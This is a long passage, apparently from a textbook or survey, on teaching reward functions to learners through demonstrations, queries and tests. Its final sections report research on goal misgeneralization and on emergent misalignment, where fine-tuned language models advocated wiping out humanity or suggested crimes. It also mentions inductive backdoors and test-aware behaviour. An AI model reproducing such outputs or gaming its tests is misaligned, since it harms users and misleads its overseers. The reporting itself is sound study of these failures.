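Each inequality confines the weights to one side of a flat boundary, which is called a half-space. The class is the intersection of all these half-spaces. In the six-cell grid, only two of the inequalities matter, because they imply the rest:

- *w*_white ≤ 0, which gives the agent no reason to wander around instead of ending the trip.
- *w*_grey ≤ 2.539 *w*_white, which makes the grey cell bad enough to justify the detour.

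If the teacher starts in the bottom middle, she goes left and then up. She could have taken an equally short route through the grey cell, so her choice shows that grey is no better than white, but not how much worse it is. A learner might conclude that a grey cell subtracts 2 points, and it would then take the short route from the top right. A demonstration that starts in the top right supplies both inequalities, so it teaches the learner what to do in every cell, including the grey one, which the teacher never enters.

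### Covering the inequalities

Cakmak and Lopes (2012) proposed choosing demonstrations by how many possible rewards they rule out. Their method draws random reward weights between −1 and 1 and computes the fraction that fit the demonstrations so far. It repeatedly adds the demonstration that reduces this fraction the most, until the fraction falls below a threshold.

The right threshold depends on the task. In the six-cell grid, the bottom middle demonstration leaves 12.5% of the possible weights and the top right one leaves about 4.9%. Either demonstration would meet a threshold of 15%, but the method could never reach a threshold of 4%.

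Brown and Niekum therefore ran the method without a threshold, stopping it when no new demonstration lowered the estimate. It still stopped too early, for two reasons. With many features, the weights consistent with the demonstrations may occupy so little of the space that the random points miss them all, and the estimated uncertainty is then zero. Ties between actions have the same effect. Suppose two routes to a door are equally good, one over carpet and one over tile, and the teacher demonstrates both. The learner can infer that carpet and tile have equal weights. The weights that satisfy this equation form a flat sheet with no volume, so the method stops, even if the learner has learned nothing about wet floors.

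Brown and Niekum's own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), doesn't estimate volumes:

1. Find the teacher's optimal policy and calculate μ for every state and action.
2. Write down the inequalities that define the policy's behavioral equivalence class.
3. Use linear programs to discard the inequalities that others imply.
4. Follow the optimal policy from each possible starting state, and record which of the remaining inequalities each trajectory supplies.
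5. Repeatedly choose the trajectory that supplies the most missing inequalities, until none are missing.

They compared the methods on 20 random 9×9 grids in which each cell had one of eight features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair. The averages were:

| Method | Pairs | Wrong actions | Value lost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 points | 5.2 | 31.4% | 1.539 | 9.5 minutes |
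| Volume, 1 million points | 6.7 | 19.6% | 1.076 | 27 minutes |
| Volume, 10 million points | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 2.9 hours |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | almost none |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1 second |

The volume method did badly partly because it gave the learner few examples. Random choice is a fairer comparison because it used about as many examples as SCOT, and it led to about fifteen times as many wrong actions as SCOT did. But those mistakes reduced the learner's reward very little, so careful selection matters most to a teacher who needs nearly every action to be right.

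Like the greedy method for the diamond game, SCOT doesn't always find the smallest set. Brown and Niekum describe it as a (1 − 1/*e*)-approximation, but that factor applies to a different problem, covering as many inequalities as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. SCOT also requires the teacher to know her reward, the environment and the learner's features, and the learner to assume that every demonstration is free of mistakes.

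### More environments and other feedback

SCOT chooses demonstrations within one environment, and these may not be enough to teach a reward that works elsewhere. In a house without stairs, no feedback of any kind can show how much a person minds climbing them. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this point and extend SCOT to many environments. Their algorithm, HSCOT, first picks environments that together supply all the inequalities available in the training environments, then picks examples within the chosen environments.

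They tested HSCOT on two kinds of grid, generating 50 layouts of each kind with the same reward and holding back ten for testing. When HSCOT used only demonstrations, it needed an average of 4.3 layouts for one kind and 5.5 for the other. The learner then had no regret on the unseen layouts of the first kind and almost none on those of the second. Examples drawn at random from the training layouts gave worse results. The guarantee doesn't cover new layouts that involve an inequality missing from all the training layouts, and the method doesn't yet handle noisy feedback or continuous environments.

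Larian and colleagues also compare demonstrations with other kinds of feedback. When the teacher could give only five examples in a small grid, demonstrations narrowed down the reward the most, because each one rules out many alternatives. With unlimited examples, comparisons between pairs of trajectories narrow it down further, because they can include outcomes the teacher avoids. For example, someone who never spills her tea or drops her mug doesn't show which she would mind more, but she can say if asked.

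### Learners that expect to be taught

In no-clash teaching, the learner considers what a teacher with a different rule would have shown. The same reasoning works for rewards. Suppose the learner sees only the trip from the bottom middle of the six-cell grid. If grey cells were bad enough to justify the detour, a good teacher would have shown a trip from the top right. The learner might therefore conclude that grey is only slightly worse than white.

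Brown and Niekum build this kind of reasoning into Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL), which scores a reward *R* by

*P*(*D* | *R*) ∝ exp(−λ × gap(*D*, *R*)) × ∏ *P*(*a* | *s*, *R*).

The product measures how well the demonstrated actions fit *R*. The gap compares how informative the demonstrations *D* and the same number of SCOT's demonstrations would be about *R*. The parameter λ sets how strongly the learner expects good teaching. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. This test favored BIO-IRL because SCOT chose the demonstrations and BIO-IRL assumes that the teacher uses SCOT.

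People change their behavior when they teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked people to cross a grid with three colors of tile, where stepping on each color either was safe or lost them 2 points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them. Those teaching visited more of the safe colors and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles. Even standard IRL algorithms learned better from these demonstrations.

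A robot that expects to be taught risks misreading a person who is simply doing the task. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk to a goal and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always allowed, and the two routes are equally good. If grass is allowed, someone who isn't teaching walks on it half the time, while a teacher always does, to show that it is allowed.

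Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. Its estimate of the chance that grass is allowed falls to one third if it assumes she isn't teaching, and to zero if it assumes she is. If she was in fact just walking to the goal, a robot that assumed she was teaching has become certain on weak evidence, and it would have no reason to ask her about the grass.

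Milli and Dragan prove that the mismatch is never worse in the other direction. They rank the four combinations by a payoff that person and robot share, from best to worst, allowing for ties:

1. The person teaches, and the robot expects it.
2. The person teaches, but the robot doesn't expect it.
3. The person doesn't teach, and the robot doesn't expect it.
4. The person doesn't teach, but the robot expects it.

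The proof assumes that each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, so 1 is at least as good as 2, and 3 is at least as good as 4. It also assumes that teaching helps, or at least doesn't harm, a robot that doesn't expect it, so 2 is at least as good as 3.

On the data from Ho and colleagues' participants, the robot that didn't expect teaching did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is probably because people vary in how much they teach. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. So it seems safer for a robot to treat demonstrations as ordinary behavior unless its designers have good evidence about how its users teach.

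Human learners also form expectations from the demonstrations they see. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a delivery robot that is penalized as much for crossing mud as for taking three steps. People who first see it take two extra steps to avoid mud may expect it to take four extra steps elsewhere, so seeing it go straight through the mud there is informative. SCOT can misjudge how informative this is to a person because it compares the robot's path only with paths that depart from it by one action. Choosing demonstrations that would contradict people's likely expectations improved their predictions on difficult tests but made them worse on easy ones.

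### Features the learner cannot see

In the diamond game, the learner had a color feature that the teacher didn't know about. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) studies the reverse case, where the learner can't detect some of the features the teacher cares about. It shows that optimal demonstrations may then be a poor way to teach.

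In their example, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can detect only whether it is in the middle cell, and it tries to be there as often as the teacher is. If the teacher demonstrates the best policy, which is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells, she earns an average of 0.75 per step. But the learner could match her visits to the middle cell equally well by going left and alternating between the first two cells, which earns −0.75. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, the learner ends up with either 0.25 or −0.25. The teacher gives up some reward in the best case to avoid a much worse outcome.

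Haug and colleagues define the teaching risk ρ as the length of the part of the true weights that the learner can't detect, if all the weights together have length 1. They prove that the learner's true reward differs from the teacher's by less than

ε/σ + ρ*d*.

Here ε is an upper bound on how far the learner is from matching the teacher's behavior in the features it can detect, and σ measures how strongly differences in behavior show up in those features. *d* is the largest possible difference between the feature totals of two policies. In the row of five cells, the middle cell has a reward of zero, so the learner detects none of the weights that matter and ρ is 1, the maximum.

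More demonstrations can reduce ε but not ρ. To reduce ρ, the teacher has to give the learner new features, for example by installing a sensor. Haug and colleagues' algorithm adds whichever available feature reduces ρ the most, and it consistently beat adding features at random. The bound is often pessimistic, since many learners with a high ρ still did well. The teacher also has to know what the learner can detect.

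Explaining the task in words may not solve the problem. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared teaching by language with teaching by demonstration in a cooperative game. Differences in what the teacher and learner could perceive harmed teaching by language more, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

### Testing the robot's reward

A teacher who isn't sure what the robot has learned can test it. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a short set of questions that, like a driving test, works for any robot. They call a robot ε-aligned if, from every state, its policy earns a total within ε of the best possible under the person's reward, and exactly aligned if ε = 0.

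Even if a test confirms that the robot's reward is in the behavioral equivalence class, the robot may still behave wrongly. In the six-cell grid, the class includes a reward of 0 for white cells and −1 for grey ones. The teacher's policy is optimal for that reward, but so is wandering among the white cells forever. This contradicts Brown and Niekum's claim that any non-constant reward in the class leads to the right behavior.

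The exact test therefore requires that, in every state, each action that is best under the person's reward has a strictly higher value under the robot's weights than every action that is not. In the six-cell grid, this means *w*_white < 0 and *w*_grey < 2.539 *w*_white. The tester can ask the robot for its weights or, if there are *k* features, work them out from its rewards in at most *k* suitable states. She can also ask which of two trajectories the robot prefers. For a grid representing an island surrounded by water, two such questions were enough.

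The proof assumes that the robot acts optimally for some reward, that this reward is a weighted sum of features the tester also knows, and that the robot's answers are accurate. Under these assumptions, every robot that passes is exactly aligned, but an aligned robot can still fail. Suppose a person likes the red and blue mugs equally and dislikes the green one, while the robot ranks red first, green second and blue last. When all three are available, the robot always fetches the red mug, which she is happy with, but it fails the test because it ranks green above blue.

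If the tester can only observe actions and knows nothing else about how the robot chooses them, no finite number of questions can establish exact alignment. A robot that makes a random mistake once in a thousand choices has a 37% chance of answering a thousand questions correctly. Asking more questions lowers that chance but never to zero. This problem disappears if the tester can see the probability of each action in every state, or if she knows that the robot always acts the same way in the same state and can check all the states.

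Brown and colleagues also tried tests that can make mistakes. A test of the robot's actions along SCOT's trajectories was nearly perfectly accurate in random grids. In a driving simulation, tests built from a simulated person's preferences reached 100% accuracy, in one case with only six questions. A pilot test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate, so the difficulty of stating what people want seems to affect testing too.

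### Two environments for an infinite family

A tester who can design the environments needs only two to check a robot's behavior in every environment with the same states and reward. She rescales her reward as Amin and Singh do. In both environments, the robot can stay where it is or take the same kind of gamble they use, which leads to either the best state or the worst.

Suppose the kitchen is worth 1 to her, the living room 0.6 and the bedroom 0. With γ = 0.9, the best possible total is 10, and she wants the robot to lose at most 1 point. In one environment, the gamble offered in the living room leads to the kitchen with probability 0.55, and the robot should stay. In the other, the probability is 0.65, and the robot should gamble. If it stays in the first and gambles in the second, its own value for the living room is between 0.55 and 0.65. With more rooms, the same two environments can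 offer a different gamble in each room.

In general, the tester sets the probabilities δ below and δ above the value of each state, where δ = ε(1 − γ)/2. A robot that passes has a rescaled reward within δ of hers everywhere. It can therefore overestimate its own policy and underestimate the best policy by at most δ/(1 − γ) = ε/2 each, which limits its loss to ε. A robot that fails may still be good enough. One that valued the living room at 0.67 would fail, but it would never lose more than 0.7 points.

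Amin and Singh's method for learning an unknown reward needs more environments as the number of states or the required precision grows. The tester needs only two environments because she already knows what the answers should be. But she asks for the robot's entire policy in each one, so with 10,000 states she has to check nearly 20,000 actions.

The theorem allows the discount factor γ to vary between environments, but δ depends on γ. The tester therefore has to use the highest γ the robot will face, and the margin shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. She must also rule out a constant reward, because an indifferent robot could pass the test by luck and then do anything. The robot must also pursue the same reward in these artificial environments as in ordinary ones, even if it can tell it is being tested.

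## Letting the learner choose what it is shown

A teacher can choose good demonstrations only if she knows which rules the learner hasn't ruled out. The learner already has that information but can't yet tell which of those rules is right, so it has to choose situations that will be informative whatever the teacher does in them.

How much choosing examples helps the robot depends on *H*. Suppose good china is acceptable for up to *n* guests, for some *n* from 1 to 1,000. A teacher who knows *n* needs only two examples, and a robot that always asks about the middle of the range still in doubt needs at most ten answers. But if exactly one number from 1 to 20 is unlucky, the robot may have to ask about nineteen numbers, because each time the person uses the china, it can rule out only one.

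### Questions about cases and questions about rules

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) uses the term "membership query" for a question about a single case. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a case the rule gets wrong.

Membership queries alone can be very inefficient, even for simple machines. A lock that opens for only one string of *n* binary digits needs just *n* + 2 states, but a learner that can only try strings may need 2ⁿ − 1 attempts, or about a million for twenty digits. Angluin proves that letting the learner also propose rules doesn't help if the teacher answers only yes or no. If the teacher has to give a counterexample to a wrong rule, the learner can propose that no string opens the lock, and the teacher must then give the string that does.

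A learner can learn more by proposing a rule it knows is wrong. If the robot proposes "thirteen is the unlucky number", the person can reply that thirteen is fine, which eliminates only one candidate. If it proposes "no number is unlucky", any counterexample is the unlucky number itself. More generally, the learner can propose a rule that gives, in each case, the answer most of the remaining rules give. Every counterexample then eliminates at least half of them, so *N* rules need at most log₂ *N* proposals.

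Angluin's L* algorithm uses both kinds of query to learn finite-state machines. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describe a version that keeps a list of access strings, each of which leads to a different state of the machine, and a list of test strings that distinguish these states.

1. Start with the empty string on both lists.
2. Add one symbol to an access string, and use membership queries to check whether the result behaves like a known state on every test string. If it doesn't, add it as a new access string. Repeat until every such extension matches a known state.
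3. Build a machine from these matches and propose it.
4. If the teacher gives a counterexample, use membership queries to find the symbol at which the proposed machine first goes to the wrong state. This supplies a new access string, and the rest of the counterexample becomes a new test string. Return to step 2.

The notes apply this to strings of *a*s and *b*s in which the number of *b*s leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. We can picture a lamp with two buttons. Button *a* does nothing, and the lamp is on after three presses of *b*, after seven, and so on. The learner finds the lamp off at the start and after one press of either button, so it proposes that the lamp is never on. The counterexample *bbb* reveals a second state. The next proposal also has the lamp always off, and *bbb* refutes it again. That reveals a third state, and adding one more *b* reveals the fourth:

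| Presses so far | Lamp now | After *b* | After *bb* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | off | off | off |
| *b* | off | off | on |
| *bb* | off | on | off |
| *bbb* | on | off | off |

No two rows are the same, so these are four different states, and the third proposal is correct.

Every counterexample adds at least one state to the learner's list, which never has more states than the smallest correct machine. For a ten-state machine with two input symbols and counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, the bounds in the notes are ten equivalence queries and about 400 membership queries.

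### When the rule is in somebody's head

Few people could compare a rule they have never written down with a diagram of a ten-state machine. Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect a human expert to answer equivalence queries correctly, and suggested random testing instead. The learner draws situations at random, asks the expert what is right in each, and treats any answer that disagrees with its proposal as a counterexample. If it finds none, it accepts the proposal.

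Each proposal gives the learner another chance to accept a bad rule, so later proposals need more tests. To be 1 − δ confident that the final rule is wrong in at most a fraction ε of situations, the learner can test proposal *i* on (ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)/ε random situations. With δ and ε both at 1%, the first proposal needs about 530 tests and the tenth about 1,150. But random tests would almost certainly miss the combination of a twenty-digit lock, and the learner would conclude that the lock never opens.

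Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, also replace the membership query, instead asking the teacher which of two sequences is better. People often find this easier than giving a score. The algorithm still needs equivalence queries to guarantee an exact result. If random tests replace them, the result is approximate.

Engineers who learn a model of existing software face the same problem, and they run test suites in place of equivalence queries. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026) note in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* that these tests take up most of the interactions with the software. They reduce the testing by using what engineers already know about errors. For example, once a network connection has closed, every later message may produce an error, so the learner can skip any test that continues past that point.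 This knowledge removes machines from *H*, and it reduced the number of interactions by one or more orders of magnitude, depending on how much the engineers know.

A person who lives with a robot can answer its equivalence query gradually by correcting its mistakes. Each correction gives the robot a counterexample. But a lack of corrections never confirms that the robot has learned the intended behavior, because it may not yet have met a situation in which it would go wrong.

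### Which demonstration to ask for

A robot that is learning a reward can ask the person to show what she would do from a particular state. Brown and Niekum compared three rules for choosing that state:

- **Action entropy** (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) picks the state in which the robot is least sure what the person would do.
- **Information gain** (Cui and Niekum, 2017) picks the trajectory expected to change the robot's beliefs about the reward the most. It can favor a long trip that bears on several features over a single doubtful choice.
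- **Value at risk** (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018) picks the state in which the robot's current best guess could turn out worst. The robot calculates how much its guess would lose under each reward it considers possible, and takes the 95th percentile of those losses.

Suppose the robot is unsure about two things. It puts even odds on the person preferring the red mug or the blue one, and she loses 1 point if it picks the wrong one. It is also 90% sure that she puts hot pans straight on the table, but if it is wrong, it will scorch the wood and she will lose 50 points.

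| Choice | Action entropy | Value at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Red or blue mug | 1 bit | 1 point |
| Pan on the table or on a mat | 0.47 bits | 50 points |

Action entropy leads the robot to ask about the mugs, and value at risk leads it to ask about the pan. Value at risk can also miss a large possible loss. If the robot were 96% sure about the pan, the 95th percentile of its losses would be zero, no matter how expensive the table was.

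Brown and Niekum tested the rules on 100 random 10×10 grids with ten yes-or-no features. After each query, the robot saw the best route from the chosen state and updated its estimate of the reward. They compared the rules with random queries and with a benchmark, the demonstrations chosen by their teaching algorithm SCOT, which is given the right policy. All three rules did about equally well at first. With more queries, action entropy did no better than random choice, while information gain and value at risk did better, and value at risk came close to the benchmark.

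SCOT is only approximately optimal, so its results don't give a strict lower limit on the number of queries. The grids also favored the robots, because their hypotheses included the true reward. All three rules choose queries using the robot's beliefs. A robot with no feature for scorched wood is certain about the pan, so none of these rules would prompt it to ask about it.

### Asking about a feature

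A robot can also say which feature it is unsure about and let the person decide how to demonstrate it. Merker and colleagues detect such features by how much they vary between demonstrations. In their example of carrying a coffee cup past a laptop, the distance from the laptop varies widely, so the robot says it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for new demonstrations. It then gives the laptop distances in the new demonstrations more weight than those in the earlier ones.

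In simulations of a robot arm carrying a cup, the robot started with ten demonstrations in which the simulated person neglected one or two of four features, then asked for up to five more. When one feature was neglected, targeted requests recovered the reward better than requests about random features. They also helped when two were neglected, but how much depended on the pair. The simulated people followed the same model of attention that the robot used to interpret them, which made the task easier than it would be with real people.

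The method was less clearly successful with twelve human participants. The quality of the learned behavior, scored from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot just asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed what it had learned. Without the extra weight on the named feature, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot named it. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the weighting, more than from people giving better demonstrations. In this study the robot always named the right feature, which it might not do in practice.

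### Choosing the environment

Some questions cannot be answered in the present environment, whichever state the robot asks about. Amin and Singh let the learner decide where every action leads and then see the person's whole policy. To find her favorite state, the learner pairs the states up and lets her stay in one or move to the other. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates. The learner finds her least favorite state in the same way, then compares every other state with gambles between the two to place it on the scale. With 1,000 states, about thirty environments are enough to find every rescaled reward to within a thousandth. The number of environments grows with log(*d*/ε), for *d* states and precision ε.

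That is very few environments, but each one supplies up to 1,000 choices, and the person has to act optimally in all of them. Nobody could build most of these environments outside a simulation, so Amin and Singh also consider a learner that can choose only from a given list. It repeatedly picks the environment sure to rule out the largest volume of possible rewards, whatever the person does there. If the best possible strategy could rule out a certain volume with *n* environments, this method comes within ε of that volume using at most *n* ln(*V*/ε) environments, where *V* is the starting volume.

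They tested this by letting the learner build walls in a 10×10 maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point each and the rest were worth nothing. If someone always heads for the best square, a single maze may not show whether she also values a square on the way. Walls that force a long detour to the best square can reveal this. With only one maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged some square by more than 5 points. Choosing a series of mazes brought the estimates much closer to the true values.

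Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) uses the demonstrations so far to choose each new environment, aiming to learn rewards that also work under different transitions. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) studies a learner that has to explore to find out where actions lead.

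### Learning from corrections

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) split the reward in each task into two parts. One is a known reward for the task, such as a bonus for parking a car. The other is the person's own reward, such as her concern for pedestrians. This second part is the same in every task, and the learner has to infer it.

The learner can choose tasks by varying the known part of the reward. Suppose the bedroom is worth zero, and from every other room the person can either stay or go to the bedroom for good. If she stays in the living room when the robot charges 0.5 for it but leaves when it charges 0.75, the living room is worth between 0.5 and 0.75 to her. The robot can set a different charge in each room, so ten demonstrations are enough to find every room's value to within a thousandth, however many rooms there are. The charges also fix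 the units, so only a constant remains undetermined.

Usually the robot has to take tasks as they come. In that setting it proposes a policy for each task, and the person steps in with a demonstration only if the policy falls short of the best by more than ε. The robot keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all the rewards still possible, and acts on the reward at its center. When it makes a mistake, the demonstration rules out everything on one side of a cut through the center, and the robot draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. With *d* unknown numbers in the reward, each mistake shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(*d*+1))). Rewards within ε/2 of the true one always survive, so the volume can't shrink forever. The robot makes at most

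2*d*(*d* + 1) ln(4√*d*/ε)

mistakes, which is about 1,065 for *d* = 10 and ε = 0.1. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case any method makes a number of mistakes proportional to at least *d* log(1/ε).

This bound holds for any sequence of tasks, but the robot may never learn the reward. If the same task comes up every day, one demonstration is enough for the robot to do it properly, and the robot learns nothing more. Like Solomonoff's bound, this one doesn't limit when the mistakes can happen. It also depends on the person noticing them.

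If she can show only a single trajectory, Amin and colleagues have her start from the state in which the robot went wrong, because she might never reach that state if she started the task again from the beginning.

### Asking before acting

A correction comes too late for a mistake that nobody can undo. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an imitator that asks for help before it acts. Its environment never restarts, so one error could change everything that follows. It begins with a finite or countable list of policies the person might have, each with a positive prior weight, and at each step it does the following:

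1. Update the weights using the choices the person has made so far, and rank the policies.
2. Keep every policy whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that policy and those ranked above it.
3. Find the lowest probability that any of these policies gives to each action, and take the action with that probability.
4. With the remaining probability, ask the person to choose.

Suppose three policies remain, and they take the red mug with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and otherwise take the blue one. The robot takes the red mug with probability 0.6, takes the blue one with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. If all three policies gave the same probabilities, it would never ask.

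Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step *t*, |*A*| the number of actions and *w* the prior weight of the person's actual policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |*A*| α⁻³ (24/*w* + 12).

This limits the expected sum of the *cubed* probabilities, not the number of requests. If θₜ were 1/√*t*, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but the expected number of requests would reach about 200 in the first 10,000 steps and keep growing without limit. The theorem does guarantee that requests become rarer. For example, the expected number of steps with at least a 10% chance of a request is no more than 1,000 times the bound.

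The imitator also has to resemble the person when it acts alone, and this depends on the prior. The list must include her actual policy, and α must be well below *w*. Then, with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, the imitator keeps her policy at every step.

The unlucky numbers example shows what happens when α is too large. Suppose the robot gives a weight of 1/2 to "no number is unlucky", 1/4 to "one is unlucky", 1/8 to "two is unlucky", and so on. If α is 0.001 and no number is unlucky, it will ask about parties of one to nine at most. It will use the good china for all larger parties without asking, because the remaining rival rules have too little weight. If thirteen is in fact unlucky, the robot will get parties of thirteen wrong, because that rule has a weight of only about 0.00006, far below α. With α at one millionth, it would have asked about them.

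A small α makes the guarantees very weak. For two actions, a *w* of one in a million and an α of one in a billion, the bound on the cubed probabilities is about 5 × 10³⁴. Cohen and colleagues also prove that an event sufficiently unlikely under the person remains unlikely under the imitator, provided the environment responds to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. With the same numbers, this result constrains only events whose probability under the person is below about one in 10 to the power of 160 billion. They call the dependence on *w* a weakness and suggest having the person make every choice at first, which would often raise the weight of the right policy.

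The method did much better than its bounds in a small simulation. The imitator stood in for a travel agent recommending restaurants to three fussy clients, and it had about half a million policies to choose from. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations the clients needed. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The imitator's list of policies included the true one, an assumption that Cohen and colleagues acknowledge will often be unrealistic for a human demonstrator.

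Answering the robot's requests differs from giving it a finite set of demonstrations fixed in advance, even when the number of requests has a firm limit, as with the nine party sizes. A teacher preparing a fixed set for this robot would have to cover all nine sizes. The robot asks about a party of seven only when seven guests are coming, so it may never need that demonstration. But if the family first invites seven people after twenty years, someone still has to be there to answer.

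## What neural networks learn from ambiguous demonstrations

Cohen and colleagues' imitator determines when to ask for help by comparing the policies on a list it keeps. A neural network has no such list. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until the outputs fit the data. This produces a single rule and no record of any other rules that fit the same data. Which rule the network learns depends on its design, the training procedure and the details of the data, so researchers have mostly had to find out by experiment.

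### A bias toward simple functions

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found a bias towards simple functions before any training. They repeatedly gave a small network random weights and recorded which yes-or-no function of seven yes-or-no inputs it computed. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, so if each were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. Yet some functions came up often, and all of them were simple.

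This bias helps when the intended rule is simple but hurts when a competing rule is simpler. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. The digit and the vehicle each predicted the correct label perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the digits, accuracy fell to about chance, so the networks had relied on the digits and ignored the vehicles. More images of the same kind could not have corrected this, because both rules fit all of them.

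Nobody can yet say in general which functions count as simple for a given network. In ordinary least-squares regression, a standard method picks the smallest weights that fit. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the suggestion that deep networks do something similar as fairly recent. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) tested several measures of complexity and found that the best ones depend on the network. One pair of measures explained 92% of the variation in how well an image network generalized. Without batch normalization, a common step that rescales the network's internal signals, a very similar pair explained only 32%. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) still calls the success of large networks on new data one of the central open problems of machine learning.

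### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents learned from rewards instead of demonstrations, but the rewards were ambiguous in the same way. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

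A single training run could even produce two different wrong rules, one in the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, and another in its behavior. The critic's estimates were high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and highest just before the final wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agents kept going through it all 114 times they reached it.

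Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, and moving it in more levels reduced them further. In theory, one level with a moved coin is enough to rule out "go right", but training responds to average reward, and a rule that rarely fails loses little of it. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, found that an agent trained with the coin always at the end still got 59% of randomly placed coins, perhaps mostly by accident. At that rate, an agent that only goes right would miss the coin in 0.8% of training levels if 2% of them had randomly placed coins, and even that small loss was enough to change what the agents learned.

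*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could also find coins in the rest of it. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, however, agents that learned to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on its location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around the corner. By then, the rule "go to the corner" was failing in many of the training mazes, and a learner that discards every contradicted rule would have dropped it long before.

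In another maze, the goal during training was a yellow line, and the agents then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in the training data favored color over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and its training.

### Narrow training and broad changes

Language models face more of this ambiguity because they can already do so much before seeing any demonstrations. Engineers often teach them a new task by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and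 advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The 6,000 examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code and otherwise behave as before", and a broad one, "harm the user". *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that did not cause the broad change in behavior. In one the code was secure, and in the other the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. So insecure code alone is not enough to cause the change, and the context of the request matters.

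*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct answers to the same kinds of questions had no such effect. Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment, even though the model received only a score for each of its answers.

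The examples don't have to be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some emergent misalignment by training models to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use outdated names for birds. In other conversations, the model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century, and named the telegraph as a major recent invention.

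Domingues and colleagues measured how much the effect varies. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, then tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehavior, leaving out items from the training domain. If a model misbehaves at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ after, its score is (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*), so 0 means no change and 1 is the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed.

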